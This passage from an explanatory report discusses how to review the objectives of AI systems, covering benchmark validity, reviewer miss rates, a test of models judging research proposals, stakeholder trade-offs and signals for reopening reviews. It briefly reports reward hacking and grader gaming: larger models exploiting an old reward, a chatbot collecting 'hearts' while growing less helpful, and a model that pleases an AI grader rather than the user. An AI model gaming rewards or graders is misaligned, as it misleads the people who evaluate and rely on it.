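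With accurate ratings for all 400 hires, the convergent check would be decisive, because the correlation between staying and good work is 0.66 in the world where good workers stay and −0.40 in the world where they leave. The first two checks require people who know the job but no new data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

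In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks attend to such questions. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
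| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Even a sound exam can become a poor measure in a new setting. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME results would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

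These figures describe what researchers reported and don't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid. A benchmark without published evidence may still be a good one. The experts' judgments were also only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How many faults reviews find

There is little evidence that objective reviews work, though they have plenty to find. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, problems with labels and annotations account for 19% of the coded instances of bias. But the paper found no validated way to repair wrong or substituted labels once they are in the training data. Leveson reports that STPA found more paths to accidents than other methods in every comparison, at lower cost, but she gives no figures and developed the method herself.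 Nobody seems to have published how many flawed objectives reviewers miss or how many sound ones they reject.

SWE-bench Verified comes closest to showing how often reviewers miss faults. At least 16% of its problems had serious faults that three expert reviewers had let through. The reviewers only had to judge whether a programming task's tests matched its description, which should be much easier than judging whether cost is a fair measure of need. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned.

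An organisation could estimate its own miss rate with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two reviewers work separately on the same set of objectives. One finds 20 faults and the other 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. If a is the number on the first list, b the number on the second and m the number on both, the estimated total is

N = ab/m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers have found 25 faults, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' successes are independent. If neither can see another 20 faults because both share the designers' assumptions, their lists will not change and the estimated total will still be 30.

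Shared assumptions are therefore the most serious weakness of these reviews, because they also keep reviewers from seeing how much they have missed. The actuaries who evaluated the leading health algorithms judged them by cost, as the manufacturers did. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommends involving patients and communities at every stage, which should help with assumptions that only professionals hold. For example, a patient who has put off seeing a doctor because of the bus fare knows that people who need care don't always get it, so low spending can hide need. An actuary may not know this.

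### Whether a model can do the reviewing

Language models could make reviews much cheaper if their judgment is good enough. Nobody has tested them directly on choosing between objectives for deployed systems. The nearest test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which models judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The tasks are similar because no answer key can settle whether a proposal or an objective is worth pursuing.

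Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by a model, from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models agreed with them between 41% and 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was only just better than chance, given a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The other models' results were all consistent with guessing.

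The human figure needs qualification. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and the models had no discussion stage. In the online comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the labels are quick opinions from people who know the field.

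One of the models' mistakes is especially relevant to reviewing objectives. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to predict attacks that a safety test had missed, and the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Baig and colleagues call this an instruction-following bias. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. A reviewer with this bias would check whether a proposed objective fits the brief, even though the brief itself may be wrong.

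Models do much better when someone has already settled what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception, that already had public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the difference. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model leads on *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' taste in experimental research with that of human experts. He thinks the benchmark may be more about experimental design. In his opinion, the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted.

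A model can still help human reviewers by suggesting entries for an STPA table, looking for patients who are ill but have low bills, or writing bad answers that a rubric would accept. People can check each suggestion separately, and a poor one wastes little of their time. Letting a model approve an objective is riskier, because a mistaken approval looks just like a correct one.

### Disagreement about the intent

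A review assumes there is an intent to compare the specification with, but the people involved may want different things. Suppose a hospital asks patients, doctors and insurers to rank three possible targets for its care programme: illness, benefit and avoidable cost. Patients rank them in that order. Doctors put benefit first, then avoidable cost, then illness. Insurers put avoidable cost first, then illness, then benefit. Two of the three groups rank illness above benefit, two rank benefit above avoidable cost, and two rank avoidable cost above illness. Whichever target the hospital chooses, two of the three groups would prefer another.

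Someone has to make the trade-off, and the review can at least make that choice visible. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* calls for organisations to name such trade-offs explicitly and establish who is accountable for the results. A useful record would state which targets the hospital considered, who objected and why it chose as it did. Without this record, later reviewers may be unable to tell a deliberate compromise from a mistake.

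The intent can also change after release. A company that wanted fast workers may need patient ones when it opens a shop. The specification can become wrong without any change to the screener or its inputs.

### When to reopen a review

Monitoring can't replace a review of the objective, but it can show when a new review is due. The most useful signals give reason to doubt the standard as well as the system.

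| Signal | Example | Question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation into harm finds that the system worked as specified | An insulin pump follows its dosing rule and a patient nearly dies | What did the specification leave out? |
| Two measures of success move apart | A chatbot collects more hearts but becomes less helpful | Which measure is closer to the intent? |
| An assumption behind the label stops being true | A rival employer hires away the best staff | Does the label still represent the target? |
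| Staff often overrule the system in the same direction | Doctors keep enrolling patients with low scores | What do they know that the system doesn't use? |
| Developers train a more capable model on an old reward | Larger models park the car on the slip road | Could this model exploit the reward in a new way? |
| The system gets a new use | A hospital uses a budget forecast to choose patients | Does the old target suit the new purpose? |

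A finding that a system worked as specified needs special attention because organisations are likely to treat it as a reason to close the case. It rules out a malfunction and so makes a specification failure more likely. This holds even when the law doesn't require the company to report the incident.

An ordinary drift alarm is weaker evidence, but before resetting the baseline, whoever investigates it should check the assumptions recorded at the last review. If nobody recorded any, that alone is a reason for a review.

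Nobody seems to have measured how reliable these signals are. In a hypothetical company with 100 systems, ten have a flawed objective. Over a year, some signal from the table appears for six of the flawed systems and nine of the sound ones. If a review takes two days and always finds the flaw, reviewing those 15 systems takes 30 days, or five days for each flaw found. Reviewing all 100 would take 200 days, or 20 for each flaw, but reviewing only the 15 would leave four flawed systems in use. The company therefore also needs to review every system from time to time, even if its monitors have raised no alerts, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.
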